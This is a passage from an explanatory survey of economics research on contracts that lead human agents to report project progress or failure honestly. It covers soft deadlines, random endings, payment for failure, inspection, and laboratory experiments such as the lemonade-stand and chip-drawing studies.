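NIH also relies on reports in a way that Li's principal does not. Its grants policy, in the section *8.4.1 reporting*, requires researchers to submit complete and accurate reports, and a late one delays the next year's money and may reduce it. Programme directors at the National Cancer Institute, a part of NIH, read each report to judge whether progress justifies further support. In Li's contract the agent makes this decision himself, by working or stopping, and he loses nothing if he leaves every report blank.

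Because of this difference, research grants that come up for renewal seem more likely to encourage feigned optimism than the feigned pessimism in Li's model. Li's agent has no reason to invent a finding, because he would gain only the chance to work for a bonus too small for him. A researcher would gain another year of funding by inventing one. He also has little reason to hide a promising result from his programme director, since disclosing it would not lower his budget and might save his project.

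University licensing is a closer match. Li mentions Yale, which requires its researchers to disclose inventions promptly and pays them a share of the net revenue under a schedule in its patent policy. The inventor earns money only if the invention makes money, and a more promising disclosure does not entitle him to a larger share.

Li also cites a 1997 survey by Blumenthal, Campbell and colleagues, in which 19.8 per cent of life-science faculty said they had delayed publishing results by more than six months in the previous three years. These delays don't show that scientists hide findings from their funders, because a scientist may delay a paper to keep rivals from seeing it while telling his funder everything. Better evidence might come from contracts that pay a researcher for success, such as those between drug companies and small biotechnology firms. If Li is right, the promised payment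 should rise with the date during the research stage and then fall, and it should not depend on progress reports.

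## How can an agent be brought to admit that a project is failing?

Agents who gain from keeping a project going have a reason to exaggerate their progress or keep quiet about bad results. Researchers may want a grant renewed. Other agents may draw a salary until the project closes, spend part of its budget on something else, or enjoy the work. *Don't Kill the Goose that Lays the Golden Eggs* suggests that such benefits explain why most projects finish late. A manager's effort makes success more likely, but it also shortens the time he can expect to enjoy the job.

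False reports seem to be common. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite a 2006 survey in which 86 per cent of software practitioners had come across them, most often in estimates and status reports. Green and Taylor ask whether a principal who cannot check such reports can still use them.

### A project that needs two breakthroughs

In the model, a project needs two breakthroughs, such as finding a compound and then showing that it works. Only the agent sees the first, and he can't prove it. Both parties see the second, which completes the project. The principal pays the running costs and can commit to a contract. The agent has limited liability and can divert the money to himself.

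Both parties know from the start that the project can succeed, but only the agent knows how far it has progressed. "Failing" here means falling behind, and under the first best the principal would never stop the project.

Suppose the project costs 1 a year to run, the agent can pocket all of that money, and the finished project is worth 10. While the agent works, each breakthrough takes a year on average, so the first-best surplus is 8.

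If the principal sets a single deadline for the whole project, an agent who still lacks the first breakthrough will give up some time before it. With three months left, he has a 2.6 per cent chance of making both breakthroughs in time. The principal would have to offer him at least 9.4 to make working through those months better for him than pocketing 0.25. With one month left, she would have to offer about 25, far more than the project is worth. Green and Taylor prove that some agents will give up this way under any fixed deadline, whatever finite rewards the principal sets.

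The principal would like to dismiss the agent when he gives up, but she doesn't know whether he has made the first breakthrough. If she dismissed everyone who reported no progress, an agent who had made none would claim that he had, then divert the money until the deadline. She could instead offer him severance pay equal to what he could still divert. He would then tell the truth, and she would lose no more than if he had diverted the money, but the project would end.

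### How a soft deadline works

Green and Taylor find a better contract, in which a first deadline begins a period of probation. With the numbers above, it works as follows:

- For the first 1.97 years, the principal funds the project and asks for no reports. The agent's reward for finishing falls as time passes.
- At 1.97 years, she asks whether he has made the first breakthrough. If he says yes, she gives him another 1.32 years to finish and closes the project if he does not.
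- If he says no, she stops the clock and puts him on probation. Each month there is about a 6 per cent chance that she cancels the project. If he reports the breakthrough before she does, he gets the same 1.32 years to finish.

An agent without a breakthrough gains nothing by claiming one. If he claims one, he can pocket the money for 1.32 years, which is also how long it takes on average for the principal to cancel the project if he admits he has none. The rewards make honest work worth as much to him as pocketing the money, so he is willing to work. An agent who has made the breakthrough strictly prefers to say so, because he needs only one more and would rather have a certain 1.32 years to make it than risk cancellation next month.

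The random ending is useful because it preserves the time needed for the second breakthrough. Under a fixed deadline, every month spent looking for the first breakthrough leaves one month less for the second, but time spent on probation does not reduce the time left for the second. In the example, 57 per cent of agents on probation make the first breakthrough before the principal cancels the project, and 73 per cent of those finish in time. So about 42 per cent of the projects that enter probation succeed, whereas all of them would have ended if the principal had offered severance pay instead.

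Overall, 84 per cent of projects succeed. The rest would also have succeeded with enough time and money. The principal expects to gain 3.38. The agent expects to gain 3.29, the same amount he could get by pocketing the money for 1.97 years, lying, and then pocketing it for another 1.32 years.

The contract works only if the principal is willing to cancel projects she would rather continue. Whenever she cancels a project on probation, she gives up an expected gain of 1.86. If the agent knew she would relent, he could stay on probation indefinitely and keep the money.

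Green and Taylor also show that a small amount of paperwork benefits the principal, although a large amount does not. Suppose a progress report takes effort that the agent dislikes as much as he values a week's diverted money. The principal can then give him an extra week to finish without making a false report more attractive. She has to compensate honest agents for the paperwork, but many of them finish before the first deadline and never have to do any, whereas an agent who plans to divert the money and lie always has to do it.

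The principal gains nothing by preventing the agent from learning when the first breakthrough happens. If neither of them could tell, he would have no reason to give up near a fixed deadline, and a fixed deadline would be best. But she would expect only 3.31 in the example, slightly less than when the agent can tell. Green and Taylor prove that she always expects less when neither can tell.

They know of no funder that announces a random closing date, but they think vague policies are similar, such as the US National Science Foundation's right to withhold payments from researchers who do not report. This is weak evidence for the model, since a funder might keep its rules vague just to treat each case on its merits.

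### When a setback wipes out the work

*Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) studies a contractor who, unlike Green and Taylor's agent, can lose progress. His project is complete once he has worked for a given time without a setback, such as finding that a design does not work. Each setback sends him back to the beginning. Only he sees the setbacks and the state of the work, while the principal sees whether he delivers. As in Green and Taylor's model, both sides know the project is feasible, and the first best is to continue until it is finished.

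Because honest contractors also have setbacks, a dishonest one can pocket project money for a few months and then blame a setback that never happened. He can also hide a real setback, pocket money while pretending to make progress, and report the setback later. Feng and colleagues show that the contract only needs to deter the second trick. If the contractor gains nothing by delaying the report of a real setback, he has no reason to invent one either.

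For example, suppose the project needs a year of uninterrupted work and setbacks occur once a year on average. Funding costs 1 a year, the contractor can enjoy half of any funding he diverts, and the finished project is worth 3. The principal's best contract gives him one year and pays him 0.86 on delivery. If he reports a setback, she gives him a fresh year with probability equal to the fraction of the year that was left, and otherwise cancels the project.

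A contractor who has a setback after three months, with nine months left, gains 0.375 if he hides it and diverts the remaining money. If he reports it at once, he has a 75 per cent chance of a fresh year worth 0.5 to him, so he also expects 0.375. If the setback comes after nine months, the chance of a fresh year is only 25 per cent, but he also has only three months' money left to divert.

A fixed deadline would fail because a contractor who had a setback during the year could no longer finish in time and would divert the rest of the money. Automatic extensions would also fail because he could keep reporting setbacks forever. The principal therefore has to make an extension possible but not guaranteed.

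Under this contract, 37 per cent of projects finish on time and 21 per cent finish late. The principal cancels the other 42 per cent, even though every contractor works hard and tells the truth. If the finished project were worth more than about 3.08, she would allow more than a year at the start. She could then ignore setbacks while at least a year remained, and she would pay the contractor a bonus for delivering early.

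In an earlier version of the paper, Feng and colleagues compare their result with the failure of Virtual Case File, a software system that the FBI cancelled in 2005 after spending 170 million dollars. The FBI's director blamed the type of contract, which covered the contractor's costs and added an award fee. The best contract in the model has the same form. A cancelled project therefore doesn't prove that the contract was bad, but this also makes the theory hard to test on individual failures. A better test would be whether sponsors are more likely to cancel after a late setback than after an early one.

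### If nobody can verify the lottery

Whenever the outcome of the lottery is to cancel, the principal would gain 0.25 on average by granting another year instead, so she would be tempted to cheat. A court could hardly tell whether she had used the right odds. Feng and colleagues therefore also consider a principal who can commit to the initial schedule and the reward, but not to the lottery.

The principal will cancel some projects only if extending them is worth nothing to her on average. In equilibrium, the contractor wastes enough of his extensions to make this so. In the example, he diverts the money for the entire new year with a probability of 13 per cent. If the initial schedule is still one year, her expected gain falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

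Feng and colleagues prove that when a project has become less valuable to the principal, she never shortens the initial schedule and may lengthen it. A longer schedule makes the contractor more likely to finish before she has to decide about an extension. Bergemann and Hege's investor, who can commit only to the current round, does not have this option.

### Admitting that the project cannot succeed

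Feng and colleagues mention a variation in which a setback may turn out to be impossible to fix. The contract stays the same, except that the principal pays the contractor for reporting such a dead end. The payment equals what the contractor could have gained by diverting the money for the rest of the schedule. With nine months left, the principal would pay 0.375 and save 0.75 in funding.

*Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) studies a firm whose adviser has a similar reason to keep quiet. As Feng and colleagues describe the model, the project turns from good to bad at a random time. The adviser has private information about whether it has turned, and he wants to keep his job. He doesn't run the project, and he gets his information without effort. Madsen finds that the firm should combine a deadline with payments that fall as the deadline approaches.

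A simplified example shows why the firm needs a deadline as well as a payment. Suppose a good project earns the firm 1 a year and a bad one loses 1 a year. Projects turn bad after two years on average, and the adviser values his position at 0.5 a year. If the firm sets a deadline, it can get him to report bad news by paying him 0.5 for each year left until then. Without a deadline, he could keep his position indefinitely by staying silent, so no finite payment would be enough.

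A longer deadline lets good projects run longer, but it also raises the payment for every earlier report. The best deadline for the firm is 2.2 years. It would then pay 1.10 for bad news at the start, 0.60 after one year and nothing at the deadline. One project in three is still good when the firm closes it. If the firm did not pay for reports, it would have to close every project after 1.4 years, and its expected profit would fall from 0.90 to 0.61.

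*Optimal project termination with an informed agent* (Madsen, 2016) reports the same kind of error in a model where the firm also sees a noisy record of the project's results. The firm sometimes closes a project too early but never too late. The 2022 paper finds that the deadline should hardly respond to results at first and become more flexible as performance declines.

The deadline in Curello and Sinander's model also gets the agent to report good news, which he has reason to hide because he likes the current arrangement and knows that his report will end it.

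An agent may also be too eager for the principal to start a project. Suppose a manager wants his firm to build a plant, and the firm asks him to study the market first. If construction began as soon as he sent a favourable report, he could send one on the first day without studying anything. The firm can make this less attractive by waiting a while after a favourable report before it builds. The manager then has time to do the study anyway, and he has a reason to do it if he would also lose from a failed plant.

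In some models, the agent's work affects whether there is any bad news to report. Feng and colleagues describe one by Mayer, in which the agent can take hidden precautions against a failure that would end the project, and only he sees whether the failure has happened. The principal has to motivate him both to take precautions and to admit a failure. Li groups Mayer's paper with Rodivilov's *Monitoring innovation* (2022) and Okat and Nash's *Delegating trial and error* (2024), because in each, work produces a single hidden outcome and revealing it directly affects what the parties earn.

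A principal can also let the person who judges a project carry it out. *Simple Contracts for Due Diligence and Execution* (2025) gives the example of public-private partnerships, in which one firm often assesses whether a road or bridge is feasible and then builds and operates it. This arrangement gives the firm a reason to assess the project carefully, but only if the firm bears the consequences of a mistake. A builder who is paid whatever happens has more reason than an outside adviser to call the project feasible.

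### Setting limits without paying

Many organisations can't pay agents to report that a project is failing. A university, for example, may be unable to offer a department head a bonus for closing his own project, but it can limit how long he may continue it.

In the running example, a period's work costs 0.1 and a good project succeeds with probability 0.25 per period. Suppose the head of the department values a success a third more than the university does, perhaps because of the prestige. He would continue until his belief that the project is good fell to 0.3, while the university would stop at 0.4. The university can see how long he has worked, but only he knows whether his initial belief was 0.6 or 0.9.

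| Starting belief | Periods the university wants | Periods the department head wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11 |

The university cannot just ask the head, because one who started at 0.6 would say 0.9 to get more time. If it allows everyone three periods, it loses 0.127 whenever the project started at 0.9. If it allows ten, it loses only 0.014 when the project started at 0.6, because the head stops by himself after five periods, two later than he should. A limit of ten is therefore best as long as more than about one project in eight starts at 0.9. It makes the heads of those projects stop slightly sooner than they would choose to.

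The university could do even better if it could make anyone who asked for ten periods work all ten. A doubtful head would rather have three periods than ten, so he would ask for three, and a hopeful one would ask for ten. But the university would have to force someone to continue with a project he has given up on, and a reluctant researcher can easily pretend to work.

The principal can also base the limit on results. McClellan (2019), in *Dynamic Project Standards with Adverse Selection*, studies an agent who knows more about a project's future profitability and is biased towards continuing. The principal closes the project if its profitability falls below a threshold, which depends on the growth the agent predicted. To get an honest prediction, she has to accept a threshold she would not choose if she had his information.

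### What inspection adds

Inspection can let the principal give honest agents more time, even if it misses most lies. In Green and Taylor's example, she allows only 1.32 years after a report of progress because a liar could divert the money for just as long. Suppose she inspects the work after each such report, and the inspection exposes one false claim in three and never fails an honest agent. By our calculation, she could then allow 1.98 years without making lying more attractive. An agent who had made the first breakthrough would have an 86 per cent chance of finishing in time, up from 73 per cent.

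If the threat of inspection works, nobody lies and the inspectors find nothing. The principal is then tempted to stop paying for inspections, and once agents expect her to stop, they have a reason to lie again. So she has to commit to paying for inspections even though she expects them to find nothing. Bergemann and Hege's arm's-length investor has the opposite problem, because she does best if she can commit not to monitor the agent.

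Inspections can also slow the work. Marginal Revolution's *Oversight of cost overruns does not always help* (2019) quotes the findings of a study of 262,857 US federal projects. Officials actively oversaw contractors whose budgets were above a cutoff and waived most checks on those below it. Using this cutoff, the researchers estimated that oversight increased delays by 6.1 to 13.8 per cent and cost overruns by 1.4 to 1.6 per cent. However, these officials supervised day-to-day operations, which is more intrusive than checking a single claim of progress. The study also does not show whether inspectors would have identified projects that ought to stop.

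A cheaper option is to design the project so that both parties see an early result. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* considers projects of uncertain quality and gives the example of a start-up that has to build a prototype. Its investors learn something about the project before paying for the rest, and they can stop if the prototype fails. They don't need the founder to admit the failure, but if the prototype works, he may still know more than they do about what comes next.

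### What each tool requires

The tools differ in what the principal has to see and in which promise she has to keep.

| Tool | What she must observe | What she must commit to | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline with falling payments | The agent's report and the date | Paying for bad news, and closing the project at the deadline even if it may still be good | She closes some good projects |
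| Random ending | The agent's reports and the finished project | Cancelling projects that she would rather continue | She cancels some feasible projects |
| Time limit without payments | How long the agent has worked | Refusing a hopeful agent more time | Doubtful agents continue for too long |
| Inspection | Evidence that can expose a false report | Inspecting even when she expects to find nothing | Fees and delays |

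A deadline is the easiest of these promises for an outsider to check, since anyone can see whether the project closed on the agreed date. A random ending is much harder to check, because an agent who loses the lottery may suspect that the principal wanted to get rid of him. Green and Taylor point out that the principal could secretly draw an end date at the start of the probation instead of drawing lots every day. If she left the date in a sealed envelope with a third party, the agent could later confirm that she had kept to it.

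The right tool also depends on what the agent is hiding. Random endings help when the project is feasible and the agent may only need more time. If he knows the project can never succeed, the principal gains nothing by keeping him at work and does better to pay him for saying so or to rely on a deadline.

If both parties can see how the project is going, the principal may not need to make a long-term promise. In Bonatti and colleagues' model of such a project, the agent can save and borrow on the same terms as the principal. The principal can achieve the best result with a series of short contracts, each paying the agent for the progress made while it lasts. At every point, the agent is indifferent between staying and leaving, and the principal has nothing to gain by changing the terms.

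## Should the principal reward failure or honest reports?

In the running example, the agent can succeed only by working on the uncertain project, so a bonus for success pays for the work the principal wants. But many agents also have a safer way to get results. A chemist who has agreed to try a new process can quietly keep using the old one, and a bonus for success may reward him for doing so.

### When the agent can fall back on a known method

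In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) studies this choice over two periods. In each period the agent uses a known method, tries a new one or shirks, and the principal sees only whether he succeeds. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it works, it becomes the better choice for the next period. The principal wants the agent to try the new method first, keep it if it works and otherwise go back to the known one. She can commit to payments for both periods, and the agent has limited liability.

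For example, suppose a success is worth 50 in either period. The known method costs the agent 1 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The new method costs him 1.5 and has a 60 per cent chance of always working; otherwise it never works. Shirking never succeeds. Using the known method in both periods brings 1.40 successes on average, and trying the new one first brings 1.48.

If the principal paid the same bonus for every success, it would have to be 10, because the agent would incur 0.8 in extra costs for only 0.08 extra successes. She would pay him 14.80 on average to gain output worth 4. Manso's best contract costs her only 4.04. It pays the following totals:

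| First period | Second period | Agent's total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 5.24 |
| Failure | Success | 2.67 |
| Failure | Failure | 1.24 |
| Success | Failure | 0 |

An agent who fails twice earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The principal pays nothing for a success in the first period because the known method is more likely to produce one than the new method is. She also learns more by waiting for the second result. In this example, if the new method works once, it will work again, so a success followed by a failure shows that the agent did not use the new method in both periods.

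She pays 1.24 for an early failure because it is good evidence that he tried the new method. He fails 40 per cent of the time if he tries it and 30 per cent if he does not, a ratio of 1.33. Two successes are weaker evidence, since their probabilities are 60 and 49 per cent, a ratio of 1.22. But an idle agent also fails and would collect the 1.24, so she has to add the same amount to the reward for two successes, raising it from 4.00 to 5.24. Paying for failure still saves her money, because without it she would have to pay 6.36 for two successes, and the agent's rent would be 1.42 instead of 1.24.

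The conditions for paying for failure are narrow. An early failure would earn nothing if the new method had a 65 per cent chance of working, because two successes would then be the stronger evidence. It would also earn nothing if the new method cost the agent less than about 1.30, because he would then need no extra reason to prefer it to the known one. By our calculation, if we count only successes and ignore the cost of work, an early failure can be the stronger evidence for a method worth trying only when the known method succeeds more than half the time. Paying nothing for early success and rewarding late success is a more general result in Manso's model, and Ederer and Manso report laboratory evidence for it in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*.

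The principal also has to commit to the second period's pay in advance. With separate contracts for each period, she could not get the agent to try the new method in this example. A bonus for success in the first period would lead him to use the known method, and a bonus for failure would lead him to do nothing. Threatening to dismiss him after a failure discourages shirking but makes the known method more attractive.

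### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Manso's agent has only one new method to try. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the agent can think up as many approaches as he likes, at a cost for each. An approach is either valid or flawed, and even a valid one takes longer to succeed if the problem is hard. So a failure may mean the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

Suppose half of all approaches are valid and the problem is as likely to be easy as hard. A month's work on a valid approach solves an easy problem with probability 0.5 and a hard one with probability 0.1. If the agent spends a month on approach A and fails, his belief that A is valid falls from 0.5 to 0.412. If he then spends a month on approach B and fails again, his belief in A rises to 0.420, because the second failure suggests that the problem is hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against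 A. For this reason, the agent in the paper's model goes back to approaches he had abandoned, which he would never do if he knew how hard the problem was.

The principal pays the agent a share of the value of a success. The agent bears the whole cost of each new approach but receives only part of the benefit, so he tries too few approaches and spends too long on each, even though he does not want to shirk.

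If both parties know how hard the problem is, the agent's share should fall over time. A new approach can lead to a solution at any later date, so the principal gains most from the approaches the agent tries early. A falling share gives the agent a reason to hurry.

The agent's share may need to rise if the problem could turn out to be impossible. As failures accumulate, he becomes reluctant to pay for new approaches, while the principal, who doesn't pay for them, still wants him to try them. In one of the paper's examples, where the problem initially has a 30 per cent chance of being impossible, the share is larger for late successes. If even a hard problem can be solved eventually, any such rise is temporary, and in the long run the share falls towards the cost of an approach divided by the probability that it is valid. In another example, with a cost of 0.3 and a probability of 0.9, the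 share falls, rises and then falls again towards one third.

A rising share tolerates early failure because the agent is losing hope, whereas Manso's contract tolerates it because the principal delays payment to find out which method the agent used. When the difficulty is known, an early success should earn the most, which is the opposite of Manso's advice. Tolerating early failure is therefore not a general rule for creative work. The results on the timing of the share cover only contracts under which the agent keeps adding approaches gradually, so they leave out contracts with deadlines.

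### When production follows the experiments

In the running example, a project that fails is worth nothing. But an oil company's surveys can be useful even if they do not settle how rich a field is, because the company may use them to decide how much to drill.

*Optimal Contract for Experimentation and Production* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2017) studies an agent who first runs experiments and then produces the output. The cost of producing a unit is either low or high, and an experiment may reveal that it is low. If the cost is low, an able agent is more likely to discover this, but only the agent knows how able he is. The principal pays for the experiments, and the agent cannot shirk. If the experiments fail, the principal chooses how much to produce and pays the agent at least the cost she expects him to have.

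After failures, the two types of agent expect different costs. In one of the paper's examples, a unit costs 0.5 or 5, and the chance that it costs 0.5 is initially 70 per cent. If the cost is low, an able agent discovers this with probability 0.35 per experiment, and a less able one with probability 0.2. After three failures, the able agent expects a unit to cost 3.24, while the less able one expects 2.55 because his failures are weaker evidence of a high cost. If the less able agent had claimed to be able, the principal would overpay him by 0.69 per unit. She has to give him a rent to stop him from making this claim.

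To collect that rent, the able agent may then want to pose as the less able type. This is a gamble, because if the experiments failed, the principal would pay him based on a lower unit cost than he himself would then expect. The gamble can be worth taking only because the principal allows the two types different numbers of experiments.

When both types are tempted to lie, the timing of their pay matters because the principal should reward each type for a result that the other is relatively unlikely to achieve. The table gives an example in which the chance of a low cost is 50 per cent and the two abilities are 0.4 and 0.2. Each figure is the able agent's probability of the result divided by the less able agent's.

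| Number of experiments | Discovery in the last one | No discovery at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

The principal pays the able agent his rent for a discovery in the first experiment, which he is twice as likely to make as the less able agent. She pays the less able agent at the end of his contract. If the contract allows four experiments or fewer, she pays him for failing, because an able agent posing as less able would be least likely to collect that payment. If it allows five or more, she pays him for a discovery in the last experiment, since an able agent would probably have made it sooner. Expensive experiments lead to short contracts, so payment for failure is more likely in oil drilling than in online advertising, where a test costs little.

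In a later version of the model, *Learning from Failures* (2020), by Khalil and colleagues, the experiments are designed to find bad news. A discovery reveals a high cost, and each failure to find it makes both parties more hopeful. The able agent is now the one who always earns a rent, but the timing of the payments follows the same pattern.

### Why the experiments may go on too long

The principal may also order more experiments than is efficient. An extra experiment makes a discovery more likely, and after a discovery the parties agree about the cost, so the agent cannot profit from a difference in expectations. Even if the extra experiment fails, it may narrow that difference. In the example with unit costs of 0.5 and 5, the gap between the two types' expected costs rises from 0.22 after one failure to 1.03 after six, but falls to 0.76 after ten, because by then even the less able agent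 thinks the cost is probably high.

In the running example, by contrast, the agent's rent led the principal to stop too early. Khalil and colleagues attribute their opposite result to the assumption that the agent still produces something after the experiments fail. In the two-type model of Halac and colleagues, output after failure is zero, so nobody can earn anything from a final disagreement about costs.

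The principal can also discourage lying by changing how much the agent produces. In the 2017 version, she has the able agent produce less than is efficient after failed experiments, which reduces what a less able agent can gain by posing as able. If the able agent also earns a rent, she has the less able agent produce more than is efficient, because an able agent posing as less able would lose money on every unit.

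These results do not show that a principal should prolong experiments she cannot observe, because Khalil and colleagues leave out hidden effort, the reason for early stopping in the running example. When they allow the agent to hide a discovery, longer experimentation becomes more expensive for the principal, although too much of it may still be her best choice.

### Paying for reports that turn out to be right

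Sometimes the principal is paying for information. *A principal–agent model of sequential testing* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2012) gives the example of a drug company that wants to know whether a new drug has a side-effect. It will sell the drug in any case, but with a warning if the scientists find one. Only the scientists see the test results, so they could skip the tests and announce an answer anyway. A bonus for finding a side-effect would encourage them to claim one on the first day. However, patients' experience will eventually reveal the truth, so the company can pay for reports that turn out to be right.

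In the running example, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the side-effect exists. Each test costs the scientists 0.1 and, if the side-effect exists, finds conclusive evidence of it with probability 0.25. The company wants up to three tests, and nobody discounts the future. According to the formula, the company should pay 0.874 for a correct report of a side-effect, whenever it comes, and 1.20 if the scientists report nothing after three tests and no side-effect appears. It pays nothing if the report is wrong, even if the scientists did every test and missed a real side-effect.

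The payment of 0.874 is the same bonus that kept the agent working in the running example, where both parties could see a success. The payment of 1.20 deters guessing. Scientists who claimed a side-effect without testing would be right 60 per cent of the time, so they would expect to earn 0.524. The payment of 1.20 gives honest scientists the same expected gain after their costs, so they are willing to do the tests.

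This protection is expensive. With three tests, the company pays the scientists a rent of 0.524, of which 0.480 arises because they can lie about what they found. If the company could see the results, the rent would be 0.044, as before. The rent is smaller with fewer tests (0.453 for two and 0.400 for one), so the company tends to stop testing too early. Choosing the number of tests at random would not help the company, although a random ending helped the principal in Green and Taylor's model.

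More accurate tests can either lower or raise the rent. If each test detected a real side-effect with probability 0.5, the rent for three tests would fall to 0.440, because testing would become more attractive compared with guessing. At a probability of 0.75, the rent would rise to 0.933, because an honest scientist would lose hope quickly after a failed test, so one who had skipped a test would gain much more from staying hopeful.

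### Forecasters who learn over time

A forecaster's evidence often changes how likely an event seems without settling whether it will happen. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, study an analyst who may look for such evidence for many periods before the outcome is known. (This is Yingkai Li. Hongcheng Li wrote the model of private findings.) The analyst's reward, such as an endorsement that helps his reputation, has a fixed maximum, and the principal wants to use it to get as much work from him as possible.

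The principal should pay more for a correct forecast of the less likely outcome, because this gives the analyst more reason to study. Suppose he believes that a takeover has a two-thirds chance of succeeding, and a month's study would point to the right answer three times in four. If every correct forecast earned 1, he could predict success without studying and expect 0.667. Studying would raise this to 0.750, a gain of 0.083. If a correct prediction of success earned 0.5 and a correct prediction of failure earned 1, he could expect 0.333 from guessing either outcome and 0.500 from studying. The gain from studying would double to 0.167.

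The best rewards therefore depend on what the analyst believes, and his belief may change as he works without finding anything. Li and Libgober prove that the principal can get the most work from a contract in which the rewards for someone who has found nothing never rise over time. If they rose, the analyst could idle and then make up a report, or hide an early discovery until it earned more.

Li's bonuses for the drug scientist do rise, because the scientist can collect one only by producing a success that the firm can see, not by making a report. The principal can't check anything the analyst produces until the outcome is known, so the analyst can claim any reward still on offer.

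A single report at the end is enough to get the most work if finding nothing leaves the analyst's belief unchanged, if any evidence settles the question, or if there is only one kind of evidence to find. Otherwise, the principal may do better by accepting reports along the way. In one example with ten periods, the highest cost of work per period at which she can keep the analyst working throughout is 0.049 if she accepts early reports, but about 0.041 if she waits for a final one. With early reports, she can offer a generous reward at first to get him started and withdraw it later. If he reports only at the end, he can claim that reward however long he has worked.

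### What an abandoned project leaves unknown

These payments for accuracy work because the outcome is revealed whatever the agent reports. The company sells the drug with or without a warning, and the takeover succeeds or fails. But if a firm abandons a drug because its scientist says it cannot work, it may never find out whether he was right. Even if the project goes ahead, such payments may not be possible. Khalil and colleagues assume that the agent eventually learns the true cost of production, but that the contract cannot depend on it.

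The firm could check the scientist's report by continuing the project, but that would often cost more than the answer is worth. In the running example, ten further attempts at an impossible project would cost 1.0, the full value of a success, and a good project would still fail all ten times with probability 0.06. A rival might later succeed with the same idea and show that the project was possible, but if nobody tries, the scientist's report remains untested. A firm that wants to hear bad news about such a project has to pay for the report without checking it, as in Madsen's model.

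## What do experiments and records of real projects show?

An economist who studies an abandoned project years later usually knows even less about it than the firm that paid for it. Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman (2025) point out in *Project selection with biased advice* that an expert who knows more than the person he advises probably knows more than the researcher too. This makes it hard to compare the expert's reports with the truth.

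In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the odds and sees every choice, but the stakes are small and the tasks artificial. Company records cover decisions worth millions, but they rarely show what anyone believed. For example, if a firm keeps a weak drug in trials for too long, its managers may have hidden bad results, but they may also have believed in the drug, been unwilling to write off the money already spent, or feared for their careers.

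Nobody appears to have tested the bonus schedules of Halac and colleagues or of Li directly. Researchers have instead tested parts of the theory, such as whether people explore more when they aren't penalized for early failure, whether they give up at the right time, and whether they admit bad news.

### Paying only for late results

Manso's theory, in which the principal pays nothing for an early success, has had the most direct test. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, ran experiments with 379 people at Harvard Business School's laboratory. Most of them managed a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager recommended a location in the business district and a recipe that had worked well there. The best location was by the school, but a subject who moved there had to change at least two other things, such as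 the price and the amount of sugar, to match the old profit.

Only the pay differed between the groups. (A hundred francs were worth one dollar.)

| Pay | Subjects | Share at the best location in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per period | 51 | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 46 | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after period 10 if profits so far are below 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
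| The same, with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 78 | 65% |

As Manso's theory predicts, subjects explored most when they were paid a share of late profits only. In the first ten periods, these subjects chose a new location 82 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for subjects paid a share of all profits. Subjects on a fixed wage could also explore without losing pay, but they had less reason to do it carefully. Only 55 per cent of them kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82 per cent of those paid a share of late profits.

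The threat of an early end undid most of the benefit, because a subject could safely reach 800 francs with the old recipe. In most of the models of experimentation, the agent has no safe method to fall back on, so with an early stopping date the principal loses only the work that would have come after it. In the lemonade experiment, the threat also changed what subjects tried beforehand. Paying for failure restored part of the benefit, but subjects did better still without the threat.

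The experiment does not test Manso's more surprising prediction, that an agent who fails twice may earn more than one who succeeds and then fails. It also does not test the learning rent. Subjects learned privately which locations were good, but nobody needed to know what they believed. Risk aversion, which Manso's agent does not have, also explains part of the result. Among subjects who shared in all the profits, the more risk-averse ones were less likely to find the best strategy.

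Huang (2025) planned to recruit at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States for *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, according to the study's registration. The registry still listed the study as ongoing in March 2026.

Outside the laboratory, Ederer and Manso cite studies that link more patents, or more heavily cited ones, to long-term pay for heads of research, severance deals for chief executives and stock options that take longer to vest. They also cite work by Azoulay and colleagues on whether science funders encourage creativity by tolerating early failure. They think this evidence gives the theory some support but warn that firms and funders choose their own incentive schemes. A firm with promising research may both tolerate failure and produce more patents.

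### Knowing when to give up

The models assume that people lower their beliefs by the right amount after each failure. Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested how 56 volunteers at the University of Alaska Anchorage responded to failure. Each subject could draw a chip from a bag in each of two periods. The bag was good with probability 0.8. A known share λ of the chips in a good bag was green, and a bad bag held only black chips. A green chip could win $40, and a subject who did not draw received $6. The task is therefore an exponential bandit with a prior of 0.8 and a cost of $6 per period.

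In one version, two subjects competed for the $40. The first to draw a green chip won all of it, and neither could see the result of the other's first draw. Suppose three-quarters of the chips in a good bag are green. After drawing one black chip, a subject should think the bag is good with probability 0.5. But if it is good, the competitor has probably won already, so a second draw is worth at most $3.75, less than the $6 for not drawing. We calculate from Deck and Kimbrough's regression estimates that about seven in ten subjects chose to draw again anyway.

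When subjects could see that their competitor had also failed, fewer than a third drew again, although a second draw was then worth at least $3.75. Subjects seem to have reacted to the failures they saw but overlooked the chance that someone else had already won. A scientist who makes the same mistake may work too long without hiding anything from his employer.

Subjects did understand conclusive evidence. When a good bag held only green chips, a black chip proved that the bag was bad, and very few people drew again after seeing one. When only one chip in twenty in a good bag was green, 66 per cent took part although they would have earned more by opting out. Deck and Kimbrough asked everyone to choose as if they would make the first draw, and only then let them opt out. This may have encouraged people to take part, and some may also have enjoyed drawing chips.

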